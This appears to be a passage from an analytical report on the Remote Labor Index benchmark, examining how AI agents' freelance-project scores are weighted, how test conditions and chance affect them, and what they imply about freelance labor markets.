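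The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for models in some fields, such as coding. RLI mixes many fields, and the differences between them could hide a similar trend within illustration or music. There are too few successes to tell, since even Fable 5's 38 average fewer than two for each of RLI's 23 categories.

Jobs that take more hours tend to have higher prices, and hours do not predict failure, so price is probably a poor guide to difficulty too. But price could still predict failure even though hours do not, and the Center for AI Safety has not published success rates by price. Publishing them would be easy and would settle the question better than any argument from hours.

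Noever and McKee report a link between price and difficulty in their benchmark of tasks adapted from Freelancer.com. They write that the stronger models solved a disproportionate share of the expensive tasks. Qwen 2.5, for example, solved 1.6 times as many tasks as the smaller Mistral model and earned 1.9 times as much.

The prices in Noever and McKee's benchmark are inconsistent. They report an average of $306 for 1,115 tasks, which comes to about $341,000, but give the total as $1.6 million. If the $1.6 million is right, the tasks that Claude 3.5 Haiku solved cost $1,735 on average and the ones it failed cost only a few hundred dollars, so the expensive tasks would have been easier for it. The predicted prices were in any case based on each posting's skill tags, and a tag such as "machine learning" raised the price even after the job had been reduced to a short exercise.

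### The case for counting dollars

Payment weighting still has advantages. A result like "The agent earned $1,720 out of $143,991" is easy to understand, and the amounts come at least roughly from a market instead of from a researcher's opinion about which tasks matter.

Scoring by price also solves a problem with counting jobs, which is that job boundaries are arbitrary. The earbuds client ordered five animations and the 3D models as one project, but could have posted six separate jobs. Splitting the project would give it six times the weight in the automation rate and leave its total price about the same. A test-maker could also raise an agent's automation rate by adding a hundred $10 jobs it can easily complete, but these would add only $1,000 to a payment-weighted total.

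Money is the right unit for some questions. A company that wants to know what share of its freelance budget an agent could replace should weight jobs by what it spends on them. Large projects then count most because they take up most of the budget. Since this leaves a low effective sample size, the test needs a larger number of expensive projects, which its makers could get by oversampling them.

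For questions about freelancers, counting completed jobs is often more informative than weighting them by price. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that Upwork's management told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. On the log-normal estimate, projects in that range make up nearly three-quarters of RLI but only about 18 percent of its total price. An agent that completed all of those projects and no others would therefore have a payment-weighted score of about 18 percent. An investor would consider that score modest, even though freelancers who live on small jobs would have lost nearly all their work.

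Since neither total is enough by itself, benchmarks could publish success rates for several price ranges, such as under $100, $100 to $1,000, and over $1,000. Readers could then weight the ranges to match their own budget and see if a high dollar score came from a single project. Researchers can also use RLI's prices to track how cheaply people and agents together could complete all the projects as models improve.

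### Subtracting the cost

Dollars earned leaves out what it costs to run the agent. Yi and colleagues include this in a simple formula for the expected net value of giving a job to a particular worker:

E = sV − c

Here s is the chance of success, V is the value of the job if it succeeds, and c is the cost of the attempt. The formula can compare an agent working alone, an agent with human feedback, and a human. If one option has both a higher success rate and a higher cost than another, it is the better choice for jobs worth more than

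V* = (difference in cost) / (difference in success rate)

On UpBench, a round of written feedback from an expert raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 39.8 to 51.2 percent. Some of the gain may have come from having a second try, which Yi and colleagues did not test separately. If the feedback cost $10, it would be worth buying for jobs worth more than $10/0.114, or about $88. From calculations like this, they conclude that agents alone suit the least valuable jobs, agents with feedback the middle range, and people the most valuable. They call their model illustrative and say it omits several practical frictions and adjustments for risk.

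The formula requires the value of the job to the client, which nobody has measured. Using the freelancer's price instead gives odd results. If a job were worth exactly its price, a client who hired a perfectly reliable freelancer would gain nothing and have no reason to hire one.

There is one situation in which the price is the right number. Suppose a client has already decided to hire a freelancer at price P, but tries an agent first. If the agent succeeds, the client saves P. If it fails, the client hires the freelancer as planned and has lost the cost of the agent, a, and the cost of checking its work, k. The expected saving is

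sP − a − k

Mazeika and colleagues report that generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average in 2025, and that a judge took 11.4 minutes to assess one. If the client's time is worth $60 an hour, a check of that length costs $11.40. Manus has a success rate of 2.5 percent, so its expected gross saving on RLI's median project of $200 is $5.00. The client would come out $2.66 ahead after paying for the agent, but $8.74 behind once the cost of the check is included.

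Newer agents succeed more often but cost much more to run. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 per project for Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5.

| | Manus, 2025 | Opus 4.8, 2026 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2.5% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Expected gross saving on a $200 project | $5 | $17 | $32 |
| Cost of running the agent | $2.34 | Up to $50 | Up to $150 |
| Cost of checking | $11.40 | $11.40 | $11.40 |
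| Net result on a $200 project | −$9 | −$45 at worst | −$130 at worst |
| Project price needed to break even | $550 | $737 at most | $1,019 at most |

Fable 5 has the highest automation rate and, if it spends its whole budget, the largest loss on a $200 project. The true loss is smaller, because the Center for AI Safety set the budgets high enough that most projects would not reach them, but the Center has not published average spending. The $2.34 figure for Manus is an average over all the agents in the first round. The break-even prices assume that the success rate is the same at every price. The flat results for human hours make this plausible but do not prove it.

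A sensible client, however, would try an agent only on certain kinds of project. Someone who needs a $200 logo and knows that the agent succeeds with 90 percent of logos would expect to save $180 before costs. Even if Fable 5 used its full $150, the client would still save about $19 after paying for checking. The client needs to know the success rate for that kind of job, which neither the automation rate nor the dollar total provides.

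The checking cost in this example is probably too low. Unlike RLI's judges, a real client has no professional version to compare with the agent's, and must examine all of a good piece of work before accepting it. If checking took an hour instead of 11.4 minutes, Fable 5's break-even price would rise to as much as $1,326.

Clients who check the work can also miss bad deliverables. Suppose a client notices 95 percent of unacceptable deliverables and accepts all the good ones. Manus fails on 97.5 percent of projects, so the client would accept bad work on nearly 5 percent of projects and good work on 2.5 percent. About two-thirds of the accepted deliverables would be bad. With Fable 5, the share would fall to about one in five. Each bad deliverable would count as a saving when the client approved it, and the cost would appear later, perhaps when a builder found that the bathroom did not fit.

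## Does the score measure the model or the conditions of the test?

The agents in RLI's first round spent an average of $2.34 on each project. Less than a year later, Fable 5 could spend up to $150. It scored about six times as high as the best agent from the first round, but it also had more time and better tools, so the two scores alone can't show how much of the gain came from the model. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through tools, time, budget and prompting. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

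### RLI's two set-ups

| | First round, 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | OpenHands (a command-line scaffold), Scale AI's desktop scaffold, or the agent's own product | Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, each with an added tool for using a desktop |
| Time per project | One hour by default on the desktop | Up to 24 hours |
| Software | Little relevant software installed | Over 30 applications for 3D work, design, video, audio and documents |
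| Graphics processor | None described | One Nvidia A100 when a project needs it |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, always under $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review of drafts | By the agent itself, if at all | By a second agent that criticizes each draft |

A lack of money does not seem to have limited the first agents. Mazeika and colleagues report that every run ended before costing $30, so the agents either ran out of time or decided they had finished. The Center for AI Safety later found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Its critic agent sends them back to fix faults, which lets them use a bigger budget. The Center reports that this improves results but has not published scores with and without the critic.

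The newer set-up still limits which software agents can use. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and Fusion 360, two standard professional programs, do not run on RLI's Linux desktop, so agents have to use less capable substitutes such as GIMP and FreeCAD. Both are among the 30 applications provided in the 2026 set-up. The freelancers could use any software they liked.

An agent's score can also depend on other companies' models. In 2025, the command-line instructions told agents to use the supplied generators whenever a project needed images, speech or video. The video generator was Google's Veo 3, which often gets text wrong. If GPT-5 failed a video project because the client's name was misspelled, the failure reflected Veo's limitations more than GPT-5's.

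Conditions varied even within the first round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got extra instructions, based on tips from early users, to check its work with screenshots. Its scaffold also managed a working memory of more than a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The other agents did not get these instructions, so the first results compared combinations of model and scaffold.

### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

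The table gives selected scores from Scale AI's leaderboard as of July 2026. The 95 percent intervals were calculated for this report and account only for chance.

| Agent | Set-up | Projects completed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Command line, 2025 | 4 | 1.7% | 1–4% |
| Manus 1.0 | Its own product, 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| Opus 4.5 | RLI's scaffold with more time and software | 9 | 3.75% | 2–7% |
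| Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product | 10 | 4.2% | 2–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI with critic | 15 | 6.25% | 4–10% |
| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with critic | 20 | 8.3% | 5–13% |
| Fable 5 | Claude Code with critic and a $150 budget | 38 | 15.8% | 12–21% |

Fable 5's first published score was slightly higher, at 16.1 percent, according to *AISN #76*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, explains that the testers had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1 percent on 218 projects corresponds to 35 successes. Fable 5's score on all 240 would have been 14.6 percent if it had failed the remaining 22 projects, and 23.8 percent if it had completed them all. The later figure of 15.8 percent implies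 that it completed three of them.

How fast the best score rose depends on the starting date. In his newsletter *Import AI 464*, Jack Clark (2026) measured the rise from RLI's launch in October 2025 to July 2026. But Manus had produced the vast majority of its deliverables in June 2025. If we count from that month, the best score took about a year to rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent.

Gemini 3 Pro completed only three projects, fewer than several older agents did. The difference could come from the model, its scaffold or luck, and three successes are too few to tell which.

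### How much of the rise comes from better models?

Separating the effect of the model from that of the conditions requires an old model's score in the new set-up, which nobody has published.

| | 2025 conditions | 2026 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent of 2025 | 2.5% | Unknown |
| Fable 5 | Unknown | 15.8% |

If an agent from 2025 still scored about 2.5 percent with 24 hours, 30 applications and a critic, then nearly all of the 13-point rise would come from better models. If it scored 10 percent, more than half of the rise would come from the new test conditions, and the first results would have greatly understated what agents could do in 2025.

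The other unknown score matters too, because the two effects may not simply add up. A critic might help a strong model a lot but do nothing for a weak model that can't follow its advice. Running Fable 5 for an hour without a critic would show how much its score depends on the newer set-up.

The existing scores put a rough limit on how much of the rise came from better test conditions. Opus 4.8 ran in nearly the same set-up as Fable 5 and scored 8.3 percent. It seems safe to assume that the agents of 2025 would not have beaten Opus 4.8 under the same conditions. If so, better conditions account for at most 5.8 points of the rise, and better models account for at least 7.5 points, a little over half of it.

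Chance alone could change the 7.5-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by about 6 points in either direction. The Center for AI Safety also gave Fable 5 three times the budget because it costs more per token. An equal budget would have cut Fable 5 off earlier, but the larger one makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to the model. The Center plans to study how spending affects the results.

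Extra time and software may not have been enough by themselves. The RLI team told Brand and Burnham that it had greatly extended the one-hour limit and installed more software before it tested Opus 4.5, but the model completed only nine projects, three more than Manus. Either the first round hadn't underestimated the models by much, or the models needed something else, perhaps a critic.

A direct test would be affordable. Running GPT-5 in Codex CLI with the critic on all 240 projects would cost at most $12,000 at the limit of $50 per project, plus the cost of the human judges. The testers would have to do it while the old model was still available. Access to a model can end at short notice, as happened when Fable 5's test was interrupted.

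UpBench avoids this problem by giving every model the same simple scaffold. Yi and colleagues did this to isolate differences between the models, and they accept that the scores don't represent agents with better tools. RLI's newer approach, which uses the strongest commercial scaffold for each family of models, is better for estimating what a client could get from an agent today. To measure how fast models improve, testers have to either keep the conditions the same or rerun an old model whenever they change them.

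### GPT-5 with two scaffolds

In the RLI study, Mazeika and colleagues tested one model, GPT-5, both from the command line and on the desktop. It scored 1.7 percent from the command line and 0.8 percent on the desktop. They take the lower desktop score as a sign that models could not yet make full use of a desktop.

The evidence that the scaffold affects the score is thin, because GPT-5 completed four projects from the command line and two with the other scaffold. Suppose those two were also among the four. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of the two extra successes would be equally likely to occur with either scaffold, and both would occur with the same one half the time.

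The chess-style ranking, which draws on many more comparisons, puts the scaffolds almost level. GPT-5 scored 436.7 points with the command-line scaffold and 431.6 with the desktop one. A 400-point gap on this scale corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so with a 5.1-point gap the command-line version would beat the desktop version about 50.7 percent of the time.

The two versions also had different tools, so even a large gap would not have shown which difference mattered.

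Scale AI's leaderboard reports each agent's best result from any environment, which favors agents that get more than one try. An agent with a 2 percent chance of completing each project would complete 4.8 on average in one run, but the better of two independent runs would average about 6. At the low scores of 2025, that advantage was as large as the gap between first and second place.

### How much could be chance?

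A different set of 240 projects, collected in the same way, would have produced somewhat different scores. For an automation rate p on n projects, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Fable 5, p is 0.158 and n is 240, so the margin is 4.6 percentage points. The formula is unreliable when there are few successes, so the Wilson interval is a better method for Manus, which had 6 out of 240. It gives a range of roughly 1 to 5 percent for Manus, and the same method gives 12 to 21 percent for Fable 5. These ranges are far enough apart that luck in the choice of projects can't explain the rise from Manus to Fable 5.

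Smaller gains are much less certain, and the early rise from 2.5 percent for Manus to 4.2 percent for Opus 4.6 could easily be luck. All agents attempt the same projects, so the most informative comparison counts only the projects that one agent completed and the other did not. In the case most favorable to Opus 4.6, it completed all six projects that Manus completed and four more. If two equally good agents differed on four projects, all four would favor the same agent one time in eight.

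The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is less likely to be due to luck. The evidence for Fable 5 is weakest if the two models never succeeded on the same project, which would mean that only Fable 5 succeeded on 38 projects and only Opus 4.8 on 20. Even then, equally good models would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 40. If both models succeeded on some of the same projects, luck would be an even less likely explanation.

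Publishing which projects each agent completed, even with the projects identified only by code numbers, would replace these best and worst cases with exact results. It would also show whether newer agents complete the same projects as older agents plus some harder ones, or a largely different set.

### No questions and no revisions

A freelancer can ask the client about an unclear brief, but RLI bans its agents from asking questions, presumably because nobody is there to answer and an agent that stopped to wait would deliver nothing. The agent therefore has to guess at anything the brief leaves open, and a wrong guess can cause it to fail the project.

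The lack of revisions may matter more. Brand and Burnham note that human work often involves a long exchange in which the client explains the goal and responds to drafts. A professional's deliverable in RLI may be the third version of a design, improved by the client's comments, while the agent can submit only once.

In one RLI project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, which is long and pointed. The Center for AI Safety considers Fable 5's ring far better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded. A real client could point this out in one sentence. Fable 5 might then fix the prongs or spoil the rest of the ring while trying, and the automation rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

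The critic agent partly replaces the missing client. It can detect a corrupt file or a drawing that lacks dimensions, but it has only the brief, so it can't account for this client's dislike of rounded prongs.

If the test allowed unlimited questions and revisions, the score would partly measure the client's skill and patience, because a client who has to send ten rounds of corrections is doing much of the work. A fairer test would allow a fixed number of exchanges and report the success rate after each.

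### UpBench's second attempts

UpBench includes a simple version of such a test. After an agent failed a job, an expert marked each rubric criterion as passed or failed and wrote comments. The agent then tried again with its earlier submission and the comments in hand.

| Model | First attempt | After one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
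| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

GPT-5 gained the most from feedback, completing 45 more jobs, but it still did worse than Claude did without feedback. Some failed jobs never got a second attempt. Claude failed 194 jobs, and its figures imply that it retried about 159 of them. If it had retried the rest and passed them at the same rate, its final score would have been about 54 percent.

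These gains do not show that the feedback helped, because no control group retried the failed jobs without it. A model's output varies between attempts, so some jobs would have passed on a second attempt anyway. The scores also could not fall, because jobs that passed the first time kept their pass.

Luck could in principle explain the whole gain. Suppose every job were equally hard for GPT-5, with a 19.6 percent chance of success on any attempt. It would complete 19.6 percent of the failed jobs on a second attempt even without feedback, and it actually completed 19.0 percent with feedback. Gemini's figures are similarly close, and Claude did much worse on its second attempt than this calculation predicts.

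The jobs that failed the first time are harder than average, so a second attempt without feedback would succeed on fewer of them than if all jobs were equally hard. In the extreme case where the same jobs always fail without help, feedback would account for the entire improvement. The true effect of feedback for GPT-5 is therefore probably between zero and 14 percentage points.

A good experiment would divide the failed jobs at random into three groups. In the first, the model would make a fresh attempt with no new information. In the second, it would be told only that its first version had failed, and in the third, it would get the expert's comments. The second group is needed because being told that a draft has failed may by itself lead a model to check its work.

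The comments may also have revealed more than a client's would. The experts commented on each criterion separately and used the same rubric to grade the second attempt. The rubric for the medical blog job, for example, requires a title that isn't in the client's post, so a comment that the title is wrong could supply the right one. Real clients also reveal what they want as a project goes on, but they rarely list every condition for payment.

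More rounds might bring further gains, but UpBench provides little evidence of how large they would be. Yi and colleagues gave Claude a third attempt and fitted a curve to its three results, which suggested that it would never exceed 57 percent however many attempts it had. They warn that this ceiling is little more than a guess, because the curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only three data points.

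### Would another freelancer pass?

RLI compares agents with professionals whose work passes by definition. Nobody has measured how often a second freelancer's work would pass, so it is hard to tell how far an agent that scores 15.8 percent is from human performance.

Even a freelancer exactly as good as the first would not score 100 percent. Suppose that judges consider the two deliverables equally good in a share t of projects, and that each freelancer wins half of the rest. The second freelancer then matches or beats the first with probability

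t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

If t is 40 percent, the second freelancer scores 70 percent. An agent that scored 100 percent on RLI would therefore be better than the original professionals.

The closest thing to a human pass rate comes from Toloka's *Tendem* (2025), which compared freelancers, an AI agent and Tendem, a service in which AI and human experts share the work. Toloka sells Tendem, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It asked practitioners to write 94 tasks modeled on common jobs from Upwork and two other marketplaces, such as collecting business contacts and writing market research reports. It hired an Upwork freelancer separately for each task. One rater judged each result without knowing who or what had produced it.

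| | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork freelancers | 53.2% | 25.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| ChatGPT agent | 40.4% | 19.1% | 36.2% | 4.3% |
| Tendem | 74.5% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 1.1% |

Only about half of the freelancers' work was rated "good," meaning that it was ready for a client without changes. Another quarter was "mediocre," meaning that it needed some edits. Allowing only one submission and no corrections made the test harder for people as well as for AI agents. On a real marketplace, the client could have asked for the edits, which might have raised the freelancers' success rate to as much as 79 percent.

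Toloka's hiring rule probably made the freelancers look worse. It took the lowest acceptable bid, preferring the cheapest candidates with a job success rate above 80 percent or "promising newcomers." The freelancers cost $48 per task on average and Tendem cost $69, although Tendem's median price was lower. Toloka also recruited the raters from its own professional network. These choices make the comparison unreliable as evidence for buying Tendem, but they don't undermine the finding that hired freelancers often deliver work that isn't ready to use.

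The freelancers' lead of 12.8 percentage points over ChatGPT agent is uncertain because, with 94 tasks each, the margin of error is about 14 points. Toloka also did not tell the freelancers whether they could use AI, so some of their work may have come partly from a chatbot.

ChatGPT agent completed 1.3 percent of RLI's projects. On Toloka's tasks, its rate of good work was about three-quarters of the freelancers' 53.2 percent. Toloka's tasks were smaller and mostly involved text and data, and the rater judged each result on its own instead of comparing it with a professional's finished files. The freelancers' rate therefore can't serve as the missing human score for RLI, but it does show how different an agent's score looks when compared with a measured human rate instead of an assumed 100 percent.

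The RLI team could measure the human pass rate directly. Hiring new freelancers for 40 randomly chosen projects would cost about $25,000 at the original average price. If about half of the projects passed, the margin of error would be roughly 15 points, small enough to distinguish a pass rate near 50 percent from one near 90. Letting a second group of freelancers ask questions about the same briefs would show how much the ban on questions lowers a person's score.

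## What does a score say about the automation of work?

A job is automated when someone uses an agent for it in place of a person. A benchmark measures only whether the agent could do the job, and people who have studied RLI disagree about what its scores show about automation. The Center for AI Safety argues that RLI covers so much valuable remote work that its trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing." Brand and Burnham expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but mostly as assistants for isolated tasks. They do not think high scores would mean that agents could replace people in whole jobs.

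### Two readings of one trend

The Center for AI Safety's reading holds only if RLI's projects resemble remote work in general and clients switch to agents about as fast as agents become able to match professionals. The first condition is doubtful because the test leaves out most writing and all work that requires a conversation.

Changes in freelance demand are evidence against the second assumption. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job listings posted between July 2021 and July 2023. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, listings for work that was easy to automate fell by 21 percent compared with listings for manual-intensive work. Two years later, the best agent on RLI scored only 2.5 percent, so clients had changed their behavior long before RLI could have shown the change.

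RLI's lack of writing jobs is part of the explanation. Another part is that clients don't always need professional quality. Someone who used to pay $80 for product descriptions may be content with a passable version from a chatbot. The same may be true of translation. Claude Sonnet 4 completed only two of UpBench's 12 translation jobs, but Huxiu cites a count by the data firm Vollna in which translation posts on Upwork fell by 20 percent in 2025. It would explain both figures if clients accept rougher translations than a rubric allows, though 12 jobs is a very small sample and posts can fall for other reasons.

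Brand and Burnham note that the tasks give the agent a clear, self-contained assignment, while someone in an office has to work out what is needed and keep the company's policies and plans in mind. They therefore expect people to hand tasks to agents but keep the planning and checking, as programmers already do.

This fits employees better than freelancers. For a freelancer, the project is the whole job. The earbuds client had already planned the animations and would have checked them whoever made them. To the client, using an agent would still have been delegation, but it would have replaced the animator, who would have lost 60 hours of paid work. Brand and Burnham themselves consider RLI's tidy folders more realistic for freelance work, which comes with less background than office work.

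For employees, there are further reasons an occupation can survive when AI can do many of its tasks. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a framework covering 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, points out that customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need someone to hold accountable, and some work has to be done in person. Lower costs can also increase demand enough for employment to grow.

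Whether demand grows enough is a matter of arithmetic:

human hours = number of projects × human hours per project

If agents cut the human hours per project by 40 percent, total hours stay the same only if clients order 67 percent more projects. A benchmark can help estimate the hours saved per project, but not how many more projects clients would order.

Demand can grow for some kinds of work. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13 percent. Total income from these contracts therefore rose by about 65 percent. But this is a single category, and it includes work that exists only because of AI.

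Mazeika and colleagues make the bolder argument that an agent able to do all current remote work could probably also do jobs that do not exist yet, as long as it had not merely adapted to the test. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but those people could retrain for work that calculators couldn't do. AI may be different, they argue, because its developers are trying to give it general cognitive skills.

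This argument applies to an agent that scores near 100 percent. It is much weaker for one that scores 15.8 percent and makes good digital art but can't transcribe music. Researchers could test the argument by giving agents kinds of work that clients began to order only after the models' training ended. If agents did about as well on those as on equally demanding older kinds of work, that would be evidence of general skill.

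### The wage-loss dashboard

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety launched a public tool that estimates how much income per resident each American state loses to AI. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) lists the tool's inputs as job cuts that companies attribute to AI, the average salary of the workers affected, and the wages they could lose. The announcement cites RLI's rising scores only as background. On that description, a different RLI score for Fable 5 would not change the dashboard's estimates.

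RLI's flaws therefore don't make the dashboard wrong, and the dashboard's figures aren't evidence that RLI predicts job losses. The dashboard has its own weaknesses. Its announcement cites Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or it might replace people with AI and never mention it.

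The Center acknowledges that the dashboard ignores new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work. Ignoring people who find other work can by itself make a large difference. If 100,000 people each lost a salary of $90,000, the Center's minimum figure for a software engineer, the loss would be $9 billion a year. If half of them found equally well-paid work after six months, the loss in the first year would be $6.75 billion.

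The dashboard also misses freelancers, whose projects make up RLI. As Huxiu points out, a client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting jobs and doesn't have to dismiss anyone, so the freelancer's lost income never appears in a count of layoffs.

### What has happened to freelance demand

Studies of Upwork come closer to measuring this loss. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* describes an early one that covered 92,547 freelancers. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs fell by 2 percent and monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent, with the largest losses among the most experienced writers.

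*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) follows the market for much longer. Siddiq and Zhang began with all 201,857 freelancer profiles they could find on Upwork in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 people who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a specialty. They counted the contracts each person won in each quarter from the start of 2021 to early 2026.

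The study compared specialties by their exposure to language models to separate the effect of AI from changes that affected all freelancers. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model alone could cut to half the time or less without lowering quality. It is 0.80 for legal translation, 0.20 for accounting and 0.02 for photography. If demand for more and less exposed specialties moved in parallel before ChatGPT, then fell more for the more exposed ones, AI is a likely cause.

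Demand in the most exposed specialties fell by about 7.0 percent relative to demand in unexposed ones. The gap was 9.6 percent over the last four quarters of the study, so the effect was still growing more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

These percentages probably understate the loss for a typical active freelancer. More than half of the quarterly counts are zero, and zero has no logarithm, so Siddiq and Zhang add one to each count before taking logarithms. The 7.0 percent is therefore a fall in the number of contracts plus one. For someone who would have won two contracts in a quarter, it is 7.0 percent of three, or about 0.21 contracts, which is a loss of roughly 10 percent.

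They mainly study what clients look for when hiring. For each quarter, they predicted freelancers' contracts from four kinds of information: how freelancers describe themselves, their education and work history, their reputation on the platform, and their hourly rate. They fitted a model for each of the 16 combinations and averaged how much each kind changed the prediction.

SmarterArticles reported that the first three together became about 8 percent less important in the most exposed specialties, while price became more important. Both shifts grew with time. In the last year of the study, the decline reached 10.1 percent and the rise in price's importance reached 1.8 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for the whole period after ChatGPT. The rise in price's importance is the more interesting result, because some of the decline in the first three follows automatically from the fall in contracts,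 since the four effects have to add up to predicted demand. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI makes freelancers' work more alike, so clients have less reason to pay for a better-qualified one.

The importance of price had begun to shift slightly before ChatGPT, by about a seventh as much as it did afterward. The hourly rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so the study can show that clients paid more attention to price but not whether freelancers lowered their rates. The snapshot also omits people who had already closed their accounts, and if AI drove many of them away, the true fall in demand was larger.

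A growing number of freelancers could have the opposite effect. Upwork (2026) studied 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers and found that the share who freelance rose from 28 to 38 percent in one year. If many newcomers entered the exposed specialties, established freelancers there would win fewer contracts even if clients ordered as much work as before.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which presents November 2026 research with Upwork, looks at the part of the market where AI adds work. It finds that clients ask for AI in more kinds of projects and combine tasks in new ways. AI-related posts also had bigger budgets, as Chin and colleagues describe. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) adds that the price data run through April 2026, leave out the top 1 percent of posted prices and show only an association. Clients with large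 projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

OpenAI sells AI and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so both benefit from the message that AI brings freelancers bigger projects. But the finding is compatible with Siddiq and Zhang's, because a translator can lose work while a developer gets a larger contract to build a chatbot. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) had already reported that, in Upwork's data, generative AI was replacing simple, repetitive work and increasing demand for AI-related jobs.

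Combining tasks also changes what counts as one job. A client who once hired someone only to write a prototype may now want the same person to connect it to existing software, test it and document it. If an agent had an 80 percent chance of doing each of those four parts well, and the failures were independent, it would do most of the parts well but complete only 41 percent of the projects.

### The market moves while the test stands still

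If clients stop ordering the work that AI does well, a test that draws new jobs from the market gets harder. Suppose an agent can do 40 of 100 typical jobs, and clients stop posting 30 of those 40 because they now use AI themselves. The agent can do 10 of the remaining 70 jobs, so its score on a new sample would fall from 40 percent to about 14 percent, although it is as capable as before.

Progress can disappear in the same way. Suppose a better agent can do all of the original 40 jobs and 18 more.

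| | Original 100 jobs | 70 jobs still on the market |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40% | 14% |
| Better agent | 58% | 40% |

The better agent can do nearly 50 percent more jobs than the first, and clients have stopped hiring people for almost a third of the original work. But someone who tested the first agent on the original jobs and the better agent on a fresh sample would get 40 percent both times and conclude that nothing had changed.

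In general, if an agent can do a share *a* of the jobs and clients withdraw a share *d* of those, its score on a fresh sample is

a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)

The example uses a *d* of 75 percent, which is extreme. The largest fall Vollna reported in any category was 32 percent, for writing posts in 2025. With a *d* of 32 percent, the score would drop from 40 to 31 percent.

Data from Upwork show that the effect is large enough to matter. According to Huxiu, entry-level jobs made up nearly 15 percent of Upwork projects in 2024 and less than 9 percent in 2025. An agent that could do every entry-level job and nothing else would have scored about 6 points lower on a random sample from 2025 than on one from 2024. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on RLI is only slightly larger.

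AI is unlikely to explain the whole change. Entry-level posts fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, but posts of all kinds also fell, by 19.1 percent. Some clients may have spent less on everything or moved to another platform. Upwork (2026) also told investors, in its remarks on the third quarter of 2026, that the platform was continuing its "rotation toward higher-value, more complex work and larger clients."

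A fixed sample such as RLI's avoids this problem, since every agent faces the same 240 projects. But as the market changes, the sample represents it less well. Most of the RLI projects with known dates were up to five years old when the test appeared. If an agent learns to make a kind of logo that clients have stopped ordering from designers, its automation rate rises even though designers lose no work.

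Test-makers can get around this by keeping the old projects, drawing new ones each year, and running at least one old and one new agent on both sets, as in the table above. Comparing the agents on the same set would show how much they had improved, and comparing one agent's scores on the two sets would show how the work had changed. Test-makers would also need to know how many jobs clients posted in each category, or they couldn't tell that the original 100 jobs had shrunk to 70.

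### Autoflation

RLI has one measure that is meant to resemble an economic statistic. Mazeika and colleagues call it autoflation, and define it as the percentage fall in the cost of completing all of RLI's projects when each goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can do it acceptably:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the professionals' prices)

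An agent that fails a project is assigned an infinite cost for it, so a project that every agent fails stays with the professional. For example, professionals might charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects. If one agent completes the first for $5, another completes the second for $20 and none completes the third, the total cost falls from $1,000 to $725, which is an autoflation of 27.5 percent.

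Mazeika and colleagues describe autoflation at RLI's launch as near zero, and their other results allow a rough estimate. Manus completed projects worth $1,720, and each run cost less than $30, so autoflation was at least 1 percent. Together, the agents completed projects worth at most $6,626, the total if no two agents completed the same project, so autoflation was at most 4.6 percent.

RLI's autoflation measure can be compared with a consumer price index, which tracks what households pay for a fixed basket of goods. Statisticians collect new prices for the index every month and update the basket from time to time, but RLI's basket and its human prices never change. If every freelancer cut their rates in half, autoflation would stay the same, even though the work had become much cheaper. Autoflation also prices an agent's work at the cost of running the agent, while a client may have to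 pay for a subscription or a company's profit margin.

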